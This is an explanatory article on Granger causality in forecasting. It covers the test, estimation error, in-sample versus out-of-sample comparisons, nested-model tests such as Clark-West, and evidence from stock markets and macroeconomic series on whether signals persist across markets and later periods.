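# Do forecasts built on Granger causality hold up in other markets and later periods?

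## What a Granger-causal signal is and how a forecast uses it

A time series X Granger-causes a series Y if past values of X improve forecasts of Y beyond what Y's own past, and any other variables in the model, already give. The econometrician Clive Granger proposed this definition in 1969, and economists and traders have used it since to look for forecasting signals. Despite the name, the relation is about prediction, so a forecaster who finds that X Granger-causes Y still does not know what would happen to Y if somebody intervened to change X.

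Stock markets in different time zones are a simple example. New York closes about three hours before Tokyo opens, so a trader in Tokyo knows yesterday's US return before trading starts. Becker, Finnerty and Tucker (1990), in *The Overnight and Daily Transmission of Stock Index Futures Prices*, measured the link with futures, which are contracts on the later value of a stock index. Their Japanese data ran from January 1987 to December 1989, excluding the crash month of October 1987. The US daytime return had a correlation of 0.53 with the Japanese overnight return, from the previous close to the next open, and −0.148 with the return in the Tokyo daytime session that followed. Japanese prices had already moved by the time the market opened, and if anything had moved slightly too far.

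Suppose a forecaster had fitted a model to those three years and kept using it. The signal would keep working only if forecasts for Japan in 1990 and after had smaller errors when they used yesterday's US return than when they ignored it. Whether the same signal works for London, and whether anyone could have made money from it, are separate questions.

### The definition and the test

*Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) defines causality using forecasts based on all the information in the universe. X causes Y if removing only the past of X from that information increases the variance of the forecast error for Y. Granger called the universal information set the one "completely unreal" part of the definition. He replaced it with a specified set of series and restricted the forecasts to linear ones, so in practice researchers test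 what he called "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set".

With two series the test compares two regressions. One explains Y by its own lags, meaning its own earlier values:

$$y_t = a_0 + a_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + a_p y_{t-p} + e_t$$

The other adds lags of X:

$$y_t = a_0 + a_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + a_p y_{t-p} + b_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + b_q x_{t-q} + u_t$$

The null hypothesis is that X does not help, so that $b_1 = b_2 = \dots = b_q = 0$. The researcher fits both equations to the same T observations by least squares and records the sum of squared errors of each, $RSS_0$ without X and $RSS_1$ with it. The second sum can never be larger, because the longer equation can always set the b's to zero. The F-statistic measures whether the drop is bigger than chance would produce:

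$$F = \frac{(RSS_0 - RSS_1)/q}{RSS_1/(T - p - q - 1)}$$

In an invented example for the Tokyo case, there are 500 days and one lag of each series, and adding the US return lowers the sum of squared errors from 1,000 to 980. F is then 20 divided by 980/497, or about 10.1. Under the null hypothesis, F would exceed roughly 3.9 only one time in twenty, so the researcher rejects the null and concludes that the US return Granger-causes the Japanese one. But the squared errors fell by only 2%. A large F is evidence that the coefficients are not all zero, not that the improvement is large, and it does not guarantee better forecasts in new data.

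The same procedure extends to more variables. Rossi and Wang (2019), in *VAR-based Granger-causality Test in the Presence of Instabilities*, used quarterly US data from 1959 to 2000 on inflation, unemployment and the interest rate, with four lags of each variable in every equation. Unemployment does not Granger-cause inflation if all four of its coefficients in the inflation equation are zero. The ordinary test rejected this hypothesis with a p-value of 0.01. It did not reject the same hypothesis for the interest rate, where the p-value was 0.22, but a version of the test that lets coefficients change over time found a relation that comes and goes.

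### What else is in the regression

A Granger result always belongs to a particular set of variables, and another set can reverse it. Granger showed how with a hidden driver. In a simplified version of his example, an unobserved series $a_t$, which might be news about the world economy, feeds into X at once and into Y one period later:

$$x_t = a_t + \text{noise}, \qquad y_t = a_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

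Suppose the driver and both noise terms are independent, unpredictable from their own past, and of variance 1. A forecast from past Y alone has an error variance of 2. Adding $x_{t-1}$ lowers it to 1.5, so X Granger-causes Y. Adding $a_{t-1}$ as well lowers it to 1, and the coefficient on X falls to zero because changing X does not change Y.

A forecaster may not care that X only tracks the driver, since using X still lowers the variance of the forecast error from 2 to 1.5. But that improvement lasts only as long as X keeps tracking the driver. The best coefficient on $x_{t-1}$ here is one half. Suppose the variance of the noise in X later rose from 1 to 3, while Y depended on the driver exactly as before. A forecaster who kept that coefficient would gain nothing from the signal, and with any more noise would do worse than without it.

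The most common omission is the target's own past values. If Tokyo's returns tend to continue from one month to the next, and Tokyo and New York move together within a month, last month's New York return will correlate with this month's Tokyo return simply because it stands in for last month's Tokyo return. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2013), in *International Stock Return Predictability*, controlled for this by including each country's own lagged return in the regression, along with its short-term interest rate and dividend yield. In monthly data for 11 industrialised countries from 1980 to 2010, lagged US returns still Granger-caused returns in 9 of the 10 others, including Japan.

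A relation between two markets can also stop being detectable once a third is taken into account. *The dynamic generalized covariance measure for conditional independence testing* (2025) applies a test of dependence, designed for series whose behaviour drifts over time, to daily returns from January 2022 to March 2025. The Hong Kong index was related to the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, on the same date, but no detectable relation remained once the test took London's return into account (p = 0.797). This was not a Granger regression, but the same reasoning applies to one. The Nikkei 225, the Japanese index, depended on the previous day's S&P 500 and not detectably on the same day's, as expected from the trading hours.

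### From a pair of series to a forecast

A researcher has to choose the pair of series and the lags before running a Granger test, and matching the dates across markets can itself introduce errors. *Linkages among the Foreign Exchange, Stock, and Bond Markets* (2023) describes an automated causal search that found links from US markets to the Japanese stock market on the same calendar date. Those links are impossible because US markets open after Tokyo has closed. A forecast that relied on them would contain look-ahead, the use of information that was not available at the simulated date.

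The remaining stages are to test the relation, fit the model, and forecast data that the model has not seen. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, did all three to find out whether advertising helps forecast US consumer spending or spending helps forecast advertising. They used the 60 quarters from 1956 to 1970 as in-sample data, meaning the data used to choose and fit the models. They removed from each series what its own past could predict, checked at which lags the remainders were correlated, and used those correlations to build forecasting models. They then tested the models on the 20 quarters from 1971 to 1975, which were out-of-sample because they had not been used to choose or fit the models.

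They held data back because searching through many possible models uses up most of the information in the sample, so a test on the same data makes the chosen model look better than it is. They also thought that a definition based on forecasting should be tested by forecasting, and that comparing goodness of fit was "contrary in spirit" to that definition.

Judging a forecast requires a benchmark, which is the forecast made without the signal. For advertising, the paper's benchmark was a model using only past advertising. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average of the squared errors. The relative MSFE is the MSFE of the forecast that uses the signal divided by the benchmark's MSFE, so a value below 1 means the signal helped. The table gives this ratio for three of the paper's comparisons, along with the same ratio for the in-sample error variance.

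| Forecast target and signal | In-sample ratio | Out-of-sample MSFE, benchmark → with signal | Relative MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, from past consumption | 0.92 | 722 → 533 | 0.74 |
| Consumption, from past advertising (preliminary model) | 0.87 | 261 → 290 | 1.11 |
| Consumption, from past advertising (final model) | 0.98 | 234 → 222 | 0.95 |

The model with the best in-sample improvement was the only one that made the forecasts worse. The paper concludes that consumption probably helps forecast advertising, but it reports no good evidence for the reverse, since the 5% gain in the last row was not statistically significant. Even the 26% gain in the first row reached only about the 9% significance level, because 20 quarters is a short test. The authors wrote that they would divide the data more evenly if they repeated the study.

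Studies of stock returns often report an out-of-sample R² instead, which is 1 minus the relative MSFE, usually with the historical mean return as the benchmark. A relative MSFE of 0.99 is an out-of-sample R² of 1%. Returns are mostly noise, and Rapach and colleagues note that even a monthly R² near 0.5% can matter economically.

Ashley and colleagues estimated their models once, but most forecasters re-estimate as new data arrive and must decide how much past data to keep. An expanding estimation window keeps everything, so a forecast for 2010 uses 1980 to 2009 and a forecast for 2011 uses 1980 to 2010. A rolling window keeps a fixed length, say the latest 250 trading days, and drops the oldest day whenever it adds a new one. *A Bipartite Graph Approach to U.S.-China Cross-Market Return Forecasting* (2026) uses rolling windows to forecast Chinese stocks from the previous day's US returns.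 To forecast day t, it fits an equation to Chinese returns up to day t−1 and US returns up to day t−2, then puts the US return from day t−1 into the fitted equation.

A trader can turn the forecasts into positions by following a rule, and a backtest simulates how that rule would have done on past data. In Becker, Finnerty and Tucker's backtest on futures, the simulated trader bought at the Tokyo open after a US rise of at least 1.5%, sold after a fall of that size, and closed the position at the end of the session. The average Japanese daytime return after large US rises was negative, so buying lost money.

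The usual measure of such a rule's performance is the Sharpe ratio, its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. Between 1980 and 2010, the US stock market earned an average of 0.55% a month above Treasury bills, with a standard deviation of 4.50%, so its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.12. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives a yearly ratio of about 0.42.

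### Later data, other markets and live use

A signal can generalise to later data from the same market, to another market, or from a backtest to live use. People tend to conflate these three when they say a signal "works out of sample".

Later data can test whether the relation is stable and whether the original finding was luck. They partly support the reversal in Tokyo. *An empirical study of the contrarian strategy against US equities* (Iwanaga, 2023) again found that Japanese index futures tend to fall in daytime trading after a US rise and to rise after a US fall. A trading rule that combined this reversal with information from overnight Japanese returns had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.59. A relation can also hold on average but fail for years at a time if it depends on certain conditions. Siliverstovs (2015), for example, found most of the predictive power of lagged US returns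 in US recessions.

Another market differs in its trading hours, its companies and its investors. In the futures data of 1987 to 1989, the overnight response to New York was almost the same in London as in Japan, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.53, but the daytime reversal appeared only in Japan. A forecaster can reuse only the choice of predictor and re-estimate its coefficient in the new market, or reuse the coefficient too, which is a much stronger assumption. Rapach and colleagues estimated that a US return one percentage point higher went with a return 0.32 points higher the next month in the Netherlands and 0.11 points higher in Japan, so a model fitted to Dutch data would have overstated the Japanese effect about threefold. Success in ten countries over the same thirty years is also much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations, because their markets rise and fall together,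 and it is little evidence about the next thirty years.

Live use of a forecast also depends on whether anybody could have traded at the backtest's prices, and at what cost. *The Intertemporal Relation between the U.S. and Japanese Stock Markets* (Becker, Finnerty and Gupta, 1990) used stock index values and found that a good US day led to a good daytime session in Tokyo, the opposite of the futures result. The simulated profits vanished after transaction costs and transfer taxes. The relation itself was probably an artefact of stale prices. Exchanges computed the opening index a minute after trading began, when many of its stocks had not yet traded, so it still contained the previous day's closing prices and no trader could have bought the index at that value. *The Intraday Interdependence Structure Between U.S. and Japanese Equity Markets* (Becker, Finnerty and Tucker, 1992) found the correlation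 only in the first hour of Tokyo trading, which fits this explanation.

Much of the evidence on whether signals last comes from studies that never mention Granger but measure incremental predictive power, the reduction in forecast error from adding a predictor to a benchmark that lacks it. This applies the comparison in Granger's definition directly to forecasts, so a predictor that stops reducing forecast error is no longer useful in Granger's sense. But if the benchmark is the historical mean or a forecast of no change, a predictor may beat it only because it carries information already in the target's own past values, which would not count as Granger causality. This problem is usually small for stock returns, because past returns predict future ones only weakly. It is larger for inflation, because this quarter's inflation is a good predictor of next quarter's.

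## Why a significant Granger test can produce a worse forecast

A forecaster who adds X to a model of Y has to estimate X's coefficient, and the estimate always contains some error, which makes the forecasts less accurate. If X is only weakly related to Y, this loss of accuracy can exceed the gain from the information in X. The model then forecasts Y less accurately than the benchmark without X, even though X does Granger-cause Y.

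### Information value and estimation cost

Suppose that Y depends on the previous value of X and on noise:

$$y_t = b\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

X and e are independent of each other, have a mean of zero, and can't be predicted from the past. Past values of Y therefore don't help, and the benchmark forecast is zero. Its error is Y itself, so its MSFE is $b^2\,\mathrm{var}(X) + \mathrm{var}(e)$. A forecaster who knew b would forecast $b\,x_{t-1}$ and have an MSFE of $\mathrm{var}(e)$. The difference, $b^2\,\mathrm{var}(X)$, is how much the information in X can reduce the MSFE.

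Real forecasters have to estimate b. Least squares on an estimation window of R observations gives an estimate $\hat b$ with a variance of about $\mathrm{var}(e)/(R\,\mathrm{var}(X))$. The forecast error becomes

$$y_t - \hat b\,x_{t-1} = e_t + (b - \hat b)\,x_{t-1}$$

The estimate comes from earlier data, so it is independent of the new noise and of the new value of X. The MSFE is therefore $\mathrm{var}(e)$ plus the variance of $\hat b$ times $\mathrm{var}(X)$, which comes to $\mathrm{var}(e) + \mathrm{var}(e)/R$. Subtracting this from the benchmark's MSFE gives

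$$\text{expected gain} \approx b^2\,\mathrm{var}(X) - \frac{\mathrm{var}(e)}{R}$$

The last term is the forecast error added by having to estimate b. It does not depend on the variance of X, because a more variable X makes b easier to estimate but also increases the effect of any remaining error in b on the forecast.

Suppose both variances equal 1 and b is 0.1. X then explains about 1% of the variance of Y, which would be a useful signal for monthly stock returns.

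| Observations in the window (R) | Information value | Estimation cost | Expected gain | Relative MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | −0.0067 | 1.007 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0080 | 0.992 |

Suppose a researcher runs an F-test on 1,000 observations. The standard error of $\hat b$ is about 0.032, so the t-statistic is about 3.2 and the test correctly rejects the hypothesis that X does not help. But a forecaster who reads this result and then fits the model on the latest 60 observations will, on average, do worse than one who always forecasts zero. With 60 observations the standard error is 0.13, which is larger than $b$, and the estimate has the wrong sign in about 22% of windows.

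A signal breaks even when b equals the standard error of its estimate, which makes the expected t-statistic within the window about 1. It can therefore be worth using even if it is not statistically significant. The mistake in the example is to use a t-statistic from 1,000 observations to judge a model fitted on 60.

An expanding window, starting with 60 observations and keeping all the data up to the thousandth, would have helped. Estimation error would then average about 0.003 over the 940 forecasts, small enough for the signal to improve them. Forecasters usually keep a short window because they suspect that b has changed, in which case the old data would also introduce errors.

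*Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) derives the general version of this trade-off. If the errors have constant variance, each extra coefficient adds $\mathrm{var}(e)/R$ to the expected squared error of a one-step forecast. If the forecaster in the example used four lags of X when only the first mattered, the break-even sample would rise from 100 observations to 400. When the benchmark has its own predictors, such as lags of Y, the relevant variance is that of the part of X they cannot explain. A signal that mostly repeats the target's own past therefore adds little information but just as much estimation error.

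The same estimation error makes the in-sample result look better. Least squares picks the coefficient that fits the sample best, so it also fits some of the noise. On average, adding X lowers the in-sample squared error by $b^2\,\mathrm{var}(X) + \mathrm{var}(e)/R$, whereas the second term is subtracted in the formula for the forecast. At R = 60, the in-sample squared error falls by 0.027 while the forecast's rises by 0.007. An F-test's critical values account for the improvement that chance alone would produce, but a simple comparison of the two models' fit does not.

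Whether X holds information about Y, which in the example means whether b differs from zero, is a separate question from whether a model fitted on the available data can use that information. Clark and McCracken frame these as questions of equal accuracy "in population" and in a finite sample. Lee (2026), in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*, writes the distinction as an identity in which the gain equals the information value plus the benchmark's fitting error minus the larger model's. Granger's definition compares the best possible forecasts, so it concerns only whether the information exists. Much of the argument over how to test for Granger causality comes from people who wanted answers to different questions.

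### The case for testing on held-back data

Ashley and colleagues, in their study of advertising and consumption, wanted out-of-sample forecasts to be the main evidence. Besides the risk of searching through many models on the same data, they objected that a better in-sample fit is not "strictly operational", because it reflects how well someone could have forecast with knowledge that nobody had at the start of the sample. In the example above, the F-test uses 1,000 observations, so it measures the relation more precisely than any forecaster could have at observation 60.

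Their own results show how hard it is to reach a firm conclusion this way. To test the 26% gain for advertising and the 5% gain for consumption, they split each into the change in the variance of the errors and the change in the square of the average error, then used a regression to test both together. For advertising, the F-statistic was 1.86 with 2 and 18 degrees of freedom, a significance level of 18.4%. They halved this to 9.2% because they were testing only for improvement.

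For consumption, the two parts of the test gave conflicting results. The errors of the model that used advertising varied less, but this was significant only at the 18% level. Their average was further from zero, which was significant at the 0.1% level, so the joint test did not apply. The paper also acknowledges that any division of the data is somewhat arbitrary, and that a structural change between the two periods could spoil the comparison.

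Twenty quarters of out-of-sample data were too few. Ashley and Tsang (2014), in *Credible Granger-Causality Inference with Modest Sample Lengths*, cite simulations by Ashley with well-behaved normal errors, in which it typically took 80 to 100 out-of-sample observations for a 20% cut in MSFE to be significant at the 5% level. A 1% cut would need far more. A short test period may also be unrepresentative, for instance if X barely moved during it. Ashley had been an early advocate of out-of-sample testing, but by 2014 he and Tsang thought it feasible mainly with very long samples or with effects so strong that they hardly needed a test.

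### What splitting the sample costs

By the early 2000s, many applied researchers treated a significant in-sample result as probably spurious unless it also appeared out of sample. Inoue and Kilian (2002) argued in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that this was wrong. They called a test unreliable if it rejects a true null hypothesis more often than its stated significance level. By that standard, an F-test on a single model chosen in advance is reliable even if the model includes useless variables, because the critical values account for them.

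Trying several predictors and reporting the best makes an in-sample Granger test unreliable, because the ordinary critical values no longer apply. Inoue and Kilian pointed out that the same is true out of sample, since a researcher can see the result of a backtest and try another predictor before publishing. They derived critical values that allow for a search among a known set of linear models, and with those both kinds of test are reliable in large samples.

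The choice then depends on power, the probability that a test detects a relation that exists. Out-of-sample tests tend to have less power because they use only part of the data to judge the forecasts. Inoue and Kilian simulated a single, slowly moving predictor, like the valuation ratios used to forecast stock returns, and fitted the model on 30% to 70% of the sample. The in-sample tests were more powerful for every split and every strength of relation they tried. When a researcher had picked the better of two candidate predictors, a one-sided in-sample t-test was still more powerful than the out-of-sample tests. The ordinary F-test was more powerful than tests with a single fixed split, but not always more powerful than tests that re-estimated the model as data arrived.

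In the published version of their paper, Inoue and Kilian (2005) concluded that a difference in power better explains why in-sample tests find predictability more often than out-of-sample tests. They considered neither data mining nor unmodelled structural change under the null a plausible reason.

Inoue and Kilian's argument is sound for the question they explicitly set out to answer, which is whether X holds information. They noted that somebody choosing a forecasting model may do better with a misspecified one, as in the R = 60 case in the table. Their results therefore do not justify using a forecast that loses to its benchmark. The corrected critical values are also hard to use because they require a list of the models that were considered. Nobody has that list when many researchers have worked on the same series and only the significant results are published. Inoue and Kilian noted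 that no empirical study had yet used such critical values. Testing a signal on data from after its publication is a safer check, because the search that found the signal could not have used those data.

Ashley and Tsang proposed a compromise between in-sample and out-of-sample tests for samples of roughly 150 observations or fewer. Their procedure splits the sample at some date, fits the model to the first part and predicts the second, then fits it to the second part and predicts the first, so each observation is predicted by a model fitted without it. It repeats this for every feasible split date and takes, for example, the median of the resulting F-type statistics. The critical values come from a bootstrap, a simulation that resamples the model's errors. In their simulations, this test was only modestly less powerful than the in-sample F-test and clearly more powerful than a standard out-of-sample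 test.

They applied it to a study of exchange rates and economic fundamentals that had only 88 to 106 quarters of data. Some of that study's causal findings became stronger but held across a narrower range of cases. The procedure is a better way to find out whether X holds information in a short sample, but it does not reproduce the conditions a forecaster faces, because it assumes constant coefficients and half of it consists of predicting the past from the future.

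### When the relation ends partway through

So far b has been constant. Clark and McCracken (2002) proved in *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks* that when b changes over time, the usual F-test in large samples finds Granger causality if the relation held during any portion of the sample. The results of out-of-sample tests depend on when it held.

One of their simulations had 200 observations. Y depended on its own previous value and, until observation 100, on the previous value of X. The F-test on the whole sample detected causality in 95.7% of 10,000 trials. The researchers then forecast the last 33 observations with an expanding window. A test comparing the MSFEs of the models with and without X favored the model with X in only 11.6% of trials. This low rate is better for a forecaster, since X had stopped being useful long before the forecasts began. When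 the link instead began at observation 100 and lasted to the end, both tests detected it in about 96% of trials.

Inoue and Kilian instead take the same mathematics as evidence that F-tests are robust to breaks and that out-of-sample tests may miss a relation that held for part of the sample. The disagreement is again about purpose, since an economic historian may want to know whether money ever helped predict output, while a forecaster needs to know whether it does now. The F-test also fails completely if the coefficient changes sign halfway through the sample and the two halves cancel. Inoue and Kilian regarded this case as a curiosity because it requires an exact reversal at the exact midpoint.

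In an expanding window, data from before a break keep distorting the forecasts made after it. Clark and McCracken considered a case where Y has a nonzero mean until some date and a mean of zero afterwards. The benchmark always forecasts zero, and the rival model forecasts the average of all past data. Let $r$ be the fraction of the sample that has passed when forecasting starts, and $s$ the fraction that has passed when the mean drops to zero, with $s > r$. In large samples, the rival has the lower MSFE over the test period only if $s^2 > r$. If forecasting starts a third of the way through the sample, the nonzero mean has to last until about 58% of the way through for the rival's early gains to outweigh its later errors. In a simulation with 200 observations and 67 in the first window, the MSFE test favoured the rival in 15.3% of trials when the break came at observation 100, and in 83.8%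 when it came at observation 150.

Clark and McCracken's example from US data is the gap between ten-year and one-year government bond yields, a well-known predictor of economic growth. The gap Granger-caused GDP growth over the full period from 1954 to 2000. Forecasts that used it beat a model with only past growth in 1971–85 but not in 1986–2000. Clark and McCracken dated the change to 1984. Before then, a gap one percentage point wider went with annualised growth about 2.0 points higher in the next quarter. Afterwards, it went with growth 0.35 points higher, which was not distinguishable from zero. They then simulated an economy in which the relation stayed the same. The MSFE test detected the gap's predictive value in 74.5% of trials for the earlier period and 79.7% for the later one, so a stable relation would probably have shown up in both.

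The relation between stock prices and industrial production weakened without disappearing. The coefficient on the previous quarter's stock price growth was 0.149 until early 1984 and 0.039 afterwards, with a standard error of 0.018. An F-test on data from 1986 to 2000 suggested that stock prices still held some information about industrial production, yet forecasts that used them had a much higher mean squared forecast error than forecasts that did not.

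A variable X can pass a Granger test and still worsen a forecast if the forecaster's coefficient on it is too large. If the true coefficient is b and the forecaster uses c, including X reduces the mean squared error by $c(2b - c)\,\mathrm{var}(X)$, which turns negative once c is more than twice b. In a model fitted mostly to data from before 1984, the coefficient would have stayed well above twice 0.039 for years.

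### Testing a model against one that it contains

The standard test for comparing two forecasts comes from a 1995 paper by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. It averages the difference between the forecasts' squared errors across dates and divides that average by its standard error. Researchers compare the resulting t-statistic with the normal distribution.

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, complained that much of the later literature had used the Diebold-Mariano test to compare models, although he and Mariano had meant it for comparing forecasts. He wrote that simpler and more compelling full-sample procedures exist for comparing models, a position close to Inoue and Kilian's. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), commenting on his article, replied that the test would have had little success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those in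 surveys, because such data are scarce.

Diebold's advice suits a researcher who wants to know whether X belongs in the model. Someone who plans to re-estimate a model every month and trade on it needs to compare forecasts instead, including the errors that come from estimating the model.

Even then, the test misleads when the two models are nested, meaning that one contains the other. Models in a Granger comparison are always nested, because the model with X becomes the benchmark when the coefficients on X are zero. If X is useless, the larger model still has to estimate a coefficient whose true value is zero, and the estimation error raises its expected MSFE above the benchmark's. The average difference (benchmark minus larger model) is therefore centred below zero, while the normal distribution in the test is centred on zero. The standard error is also a problem. If both models used the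 true coefficients, their forecasts would be identical and every difference would be exactly zero, with no variance. In real samples, the test statistic's numerator and denominator both consist of estimation noise, and their ratio does not follow a normal distribution.

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, measured the consequences in 48 sets of simulations of one-step forecasts. When X is useless, a test at the 10% level should reject 10% of the time, but the uncorrected test typically rejected less than 1% of the time. A test that rejects so rarely will also miss many real signals, so a researcher who uses it and finds that X does not significantly beat the benchmark has learned very little about whether X holds information.

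One remedy is to work out the correct distribution. *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models* (Clark and McCracken, 2000) does this and provides tables of critical values. The values depend on the number of extra predictors, the number of forecasts relative to the size of the first window, and whether the window is rolling or expanding. The paper also proposes a more powerful encompassing test, which checks whether the benchmark forecast already contains everything useful in the other one. The tables apply to one-step forecasts with errors of constant variance. For longer horizons or changing variance, the distribution depends on the data, and researchers generally have to simulate it with a bootstrap.

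Clark and West offered something easier. Write $\hat y_{0,t}$ for the benchmark forecast and $\hat y_{1,t}$ for the forecast that uses X. For each date, compute

$$f_t = (y_t - \hat y_{0,t})^2 - \left[(y_t - \hat y_{1,t})^2 - (\hat y_{0,t} - \hat y_{1,t})^2\right]$$

The first two squared terms compare the models' forecast errors in the ordinary way. The third is the squared gap between the two forecasts, and subtracting it from the larger model's squared error removes the error added by estimating coefficients whose true value is zero. The researcher averages $f_t$, divides the average by its standard error, and rejects the null at the 10% level if the result exceeds 1.282 and at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.645. Forecasts more than one step ahead need a standard error that allows for correlation between successive errors.

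The expression simplifies to

$$f_t = 2\,(y_t - \hat y_{0,t})(\hat y_{1,t} - \hat y_{0,t})$$

so the test measures whether X moved the forecast in the direction in which the benchmark turned out to be wrong. In Clark and West's simulations it rejected a true null between 5% and 10% of the time at the 10% level, with a median of about 8%. They had no formal proof that the normal critical values are safe. They relied on Clark and McCracken's tables, where 1.282 was large enough in all but four of the 400 cases for rolling windows, and those four exceeded it only slightly.

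The Clark-West adjusted statistic can be significant even when adding X makes the forecasts worse. In the example with b = 0.1, the average of $f_t$ has an expected value of $2b^2\,\mathrm{var}(X)$, or 0.02, regardless of window size. With a rolling window of 60 observations and 940 forecasts, the t-statistic would average roughly 1.9, enough to reject at the 5% level. Yet the relative MSFE would be about 1.007, so the forecasts would have been more accurate without X. When a study reports a significant Clark-West statistic and a relative MSFE above 1, it has found evidence that X contains predictive information, but the estimated model that included X still forecast worse than the one that left it out.

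Testing whether the fitted model is more accurate requires a different null hypothesis, such as the one in Clark and McCracken's 2009 paper. Under this null, the coefficients on X may be nonzero, but only just large enough for the information X adds to offset the error from estimating them. In the example, that means b = 0.1 with a rolling window of 100. A bootstrap generates artificial data with a signal of that strength and shows how large a gain would arise by chance. Rejecting this null is evidence that the forecasts are better, which is a stronger conclusion than that b differs from zero. The ordinary Diebold-Mariano test is a rough substitute. According to a post in Estima's forum thread *DMARIANO*, it is conservative at short horizons, so if it favours the larger model, that model is probably more accurate.

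### Checking the benchmark's errors directly

Chao, Corradi and Swanson (2000), in *An Out of Sample Test for Granger Causality*, avoided fitting the larger model at all. If X has nothing to add, the errors of a forecast made from Y's own past should be uncorrelated with past values of X. Their test re-estimates the benchmark at each date, collects its one-step forecast errors, and checks whether the average product of those errors with lagged X is zero. For P forecasts starting after observation R, the statistic is

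$$m_P = \frac{1}{\sqrt{P}} \sum_{t=R}^{T-1} \hat\varepsilon_{t+1}\, X_t$$

where $\hat\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the benchmark's error and $X_t$ contains the latest values of X. After a correction for the error in estimating the benchmark, this leads to a standard chi-squared test. Replacing $X_t$ with a nonlinear function of itself extends the test to some relations that a linear model would miss.

They applied the tests to an old dispute in macroeconomics, whether the money supply helps predict output, and found that the conclusion could depend crucially on whether the test was in-sample or out-of-sample. The two tests use different amounts of data, so their results can differ in moderate samples even though they would agree in an unlimited sample with stable coefficients.

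Clark and McCracken's simulations with breaks help interpret such a conflict. With 67 observations in the first window and 133 forecasts, the test of Chao and colleagues detected causality in 4.4% of trials when the link had ended at observation 50, before any forecasts began, and in 94.8% when it lasted until observation 150. The encompassing tests were less dependable. In the earlier simulation, with 33 forecasts and a link that had ended at observation 100, the most powerful of them still favored the model with X in 34.1% of trials. The expanding-window model had kept part of its old coefficient on X, and its useless forecasts were sometimes correlated with the benchmark's errors by chance.

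However, Clark and West found that the test of Chao and colleagues was somewhat less powerful than their own when the relation was stable. It also has the same limit as the Clark-West statistic. A correlation between X and the benchmark's errors shows that X contains information the benchmark misses, but not whether a forecaster could estimate the coefficient well enough to benefit from it.

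## How the signals perform in later periods

Asset prices look like good signals for forecasting the economy because interest rates, share prices and exchange rates respond quickly to investors' expectations and, unlike GDP, are not revised later. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested whether such signals last, using up to 43 quarterly series for each of seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) from 1959 to 1999. Most of the series were asset prices, and the rest measured economic activity, wages, prices and the money supply.

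Stock and Watson's benchmark model forecast inflation or output growth from the target's own past values, and the rival model added the lags of one other series. Both models used an expanding window and started forecasting after about ten years of data, so forecasts using the longest series began in 1971. Stock and Watson calculated the relative MSFE separately for 1971–84 and 1985–99. Unless otherwise stated, the results below are for forecasts four quarters ahead.

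### The term spread before and after 1984

The best-known signal in the study is the term spread, the interest rate on long-term government bonds minus a short-term rate. Short-term rates tend to be high when the central bank is restraining the economy, so a low or negative spread often comes before slow growth. In the US, adding the spread to the benchmark cut the MSFE of GDP growth forecasts to 0.48 times the benchmark's in 1971–84, but raised it to 2.51 times the benchmark's in 1985–99. In Germany the ratio rose from 0.51 to 1.09.

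The US benchmark became much harder to beat because GDP growth became steadier. The benchmark's root mean squared error fell from 3.19 to 1.31 percentage points between the two periods. The typical error of the term-spread forecasts, calculated from these figures and the relative MSFEs, only fell from about 2.2 points to 2.1. The model kept predicting swings in growth that no longer occurred, which fits the sharp drop that Clark and McCracken found in the coefficient on a similar spread.

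The spread between the overnight interest rate and the long-term bond rate gave some warning of the US recession that began in March 2001. The overnight rate was above the bond rate from June 2000 to March 2001, but the model's forecast of growth over the next four quarters never fell below 1.9%.

The paper-bill spread failed more clearly. It is the gap between the interest rates that companies and the US government pay on three- or six-month debt. Studies using data up to 1988 and 1990, one of them by Stock and Watson, found that it strongly predicted output growth. But it did not rise sharply before the recession of 1990–91, and it was small and falling from August 2000 to the end of 2001.

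### Whether early success carried over

To check that they had not picked bad examples, Stock and Watson counted how often each asset price beat the benchmark in each period. Their table covers 211 combinations of country, asset price and target for inflation, and another 211 for output growth.

| Result against the benchmark | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Better in both periods | 6% | 10% |
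| Better only in 1971–84 | 18% | 21% |
| Better only in 1985–99 | 29% | 16% |
| Worse in both periods | 46% | 53% |
| Better in both, if success in one period were unrelated to success in the other | 9% | 8% |

The last row is the product of the success rates in the two periods, which is the share of forecasts expected to succeed in both by chance. For inflation, 25% of the forecasts beat the benchmark in the first period and 36% in the second, so the expected share is about 9%. The actual share was 6%. About a quarter of the inflation signals that worked in the first period also worked in the second, compared with almost two-fifths of those that failed in the first. For output growth, the earlier successes did a little better in the second period than the earlier failures, with about a third of them working compared with slightly under a quarter of the failures.

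Larger gains in forecast accuracy in the first period were not followed by larger gains in the second. The correlation between the logarithms of the relative mean squared forecast errors (MSFEs) in the two periods was −0.22 for inflation and −0.21 for output growth.

The pattern was similar in most countries. The next table gives the share of all predictors, not only asset prices, that beat the benchmark in both periods, with the share expected by chance in brackets.

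| Country | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10% (15%) | 24% (21%) |
| France | 14% (11%) | 14% (10%) |
| Germany | 12% (11%) | 14% (11%) |
| Italy | 21% (11%) | 11% (9%) |
| Japan | 9% (5%) | 4% (4%) |
| United Kingdom | 14% (8%) | 14% (17%) |
| United States | 5% (7%) | 10% (12%) |
| All seven | 11% (10%) | 13% (12%) |

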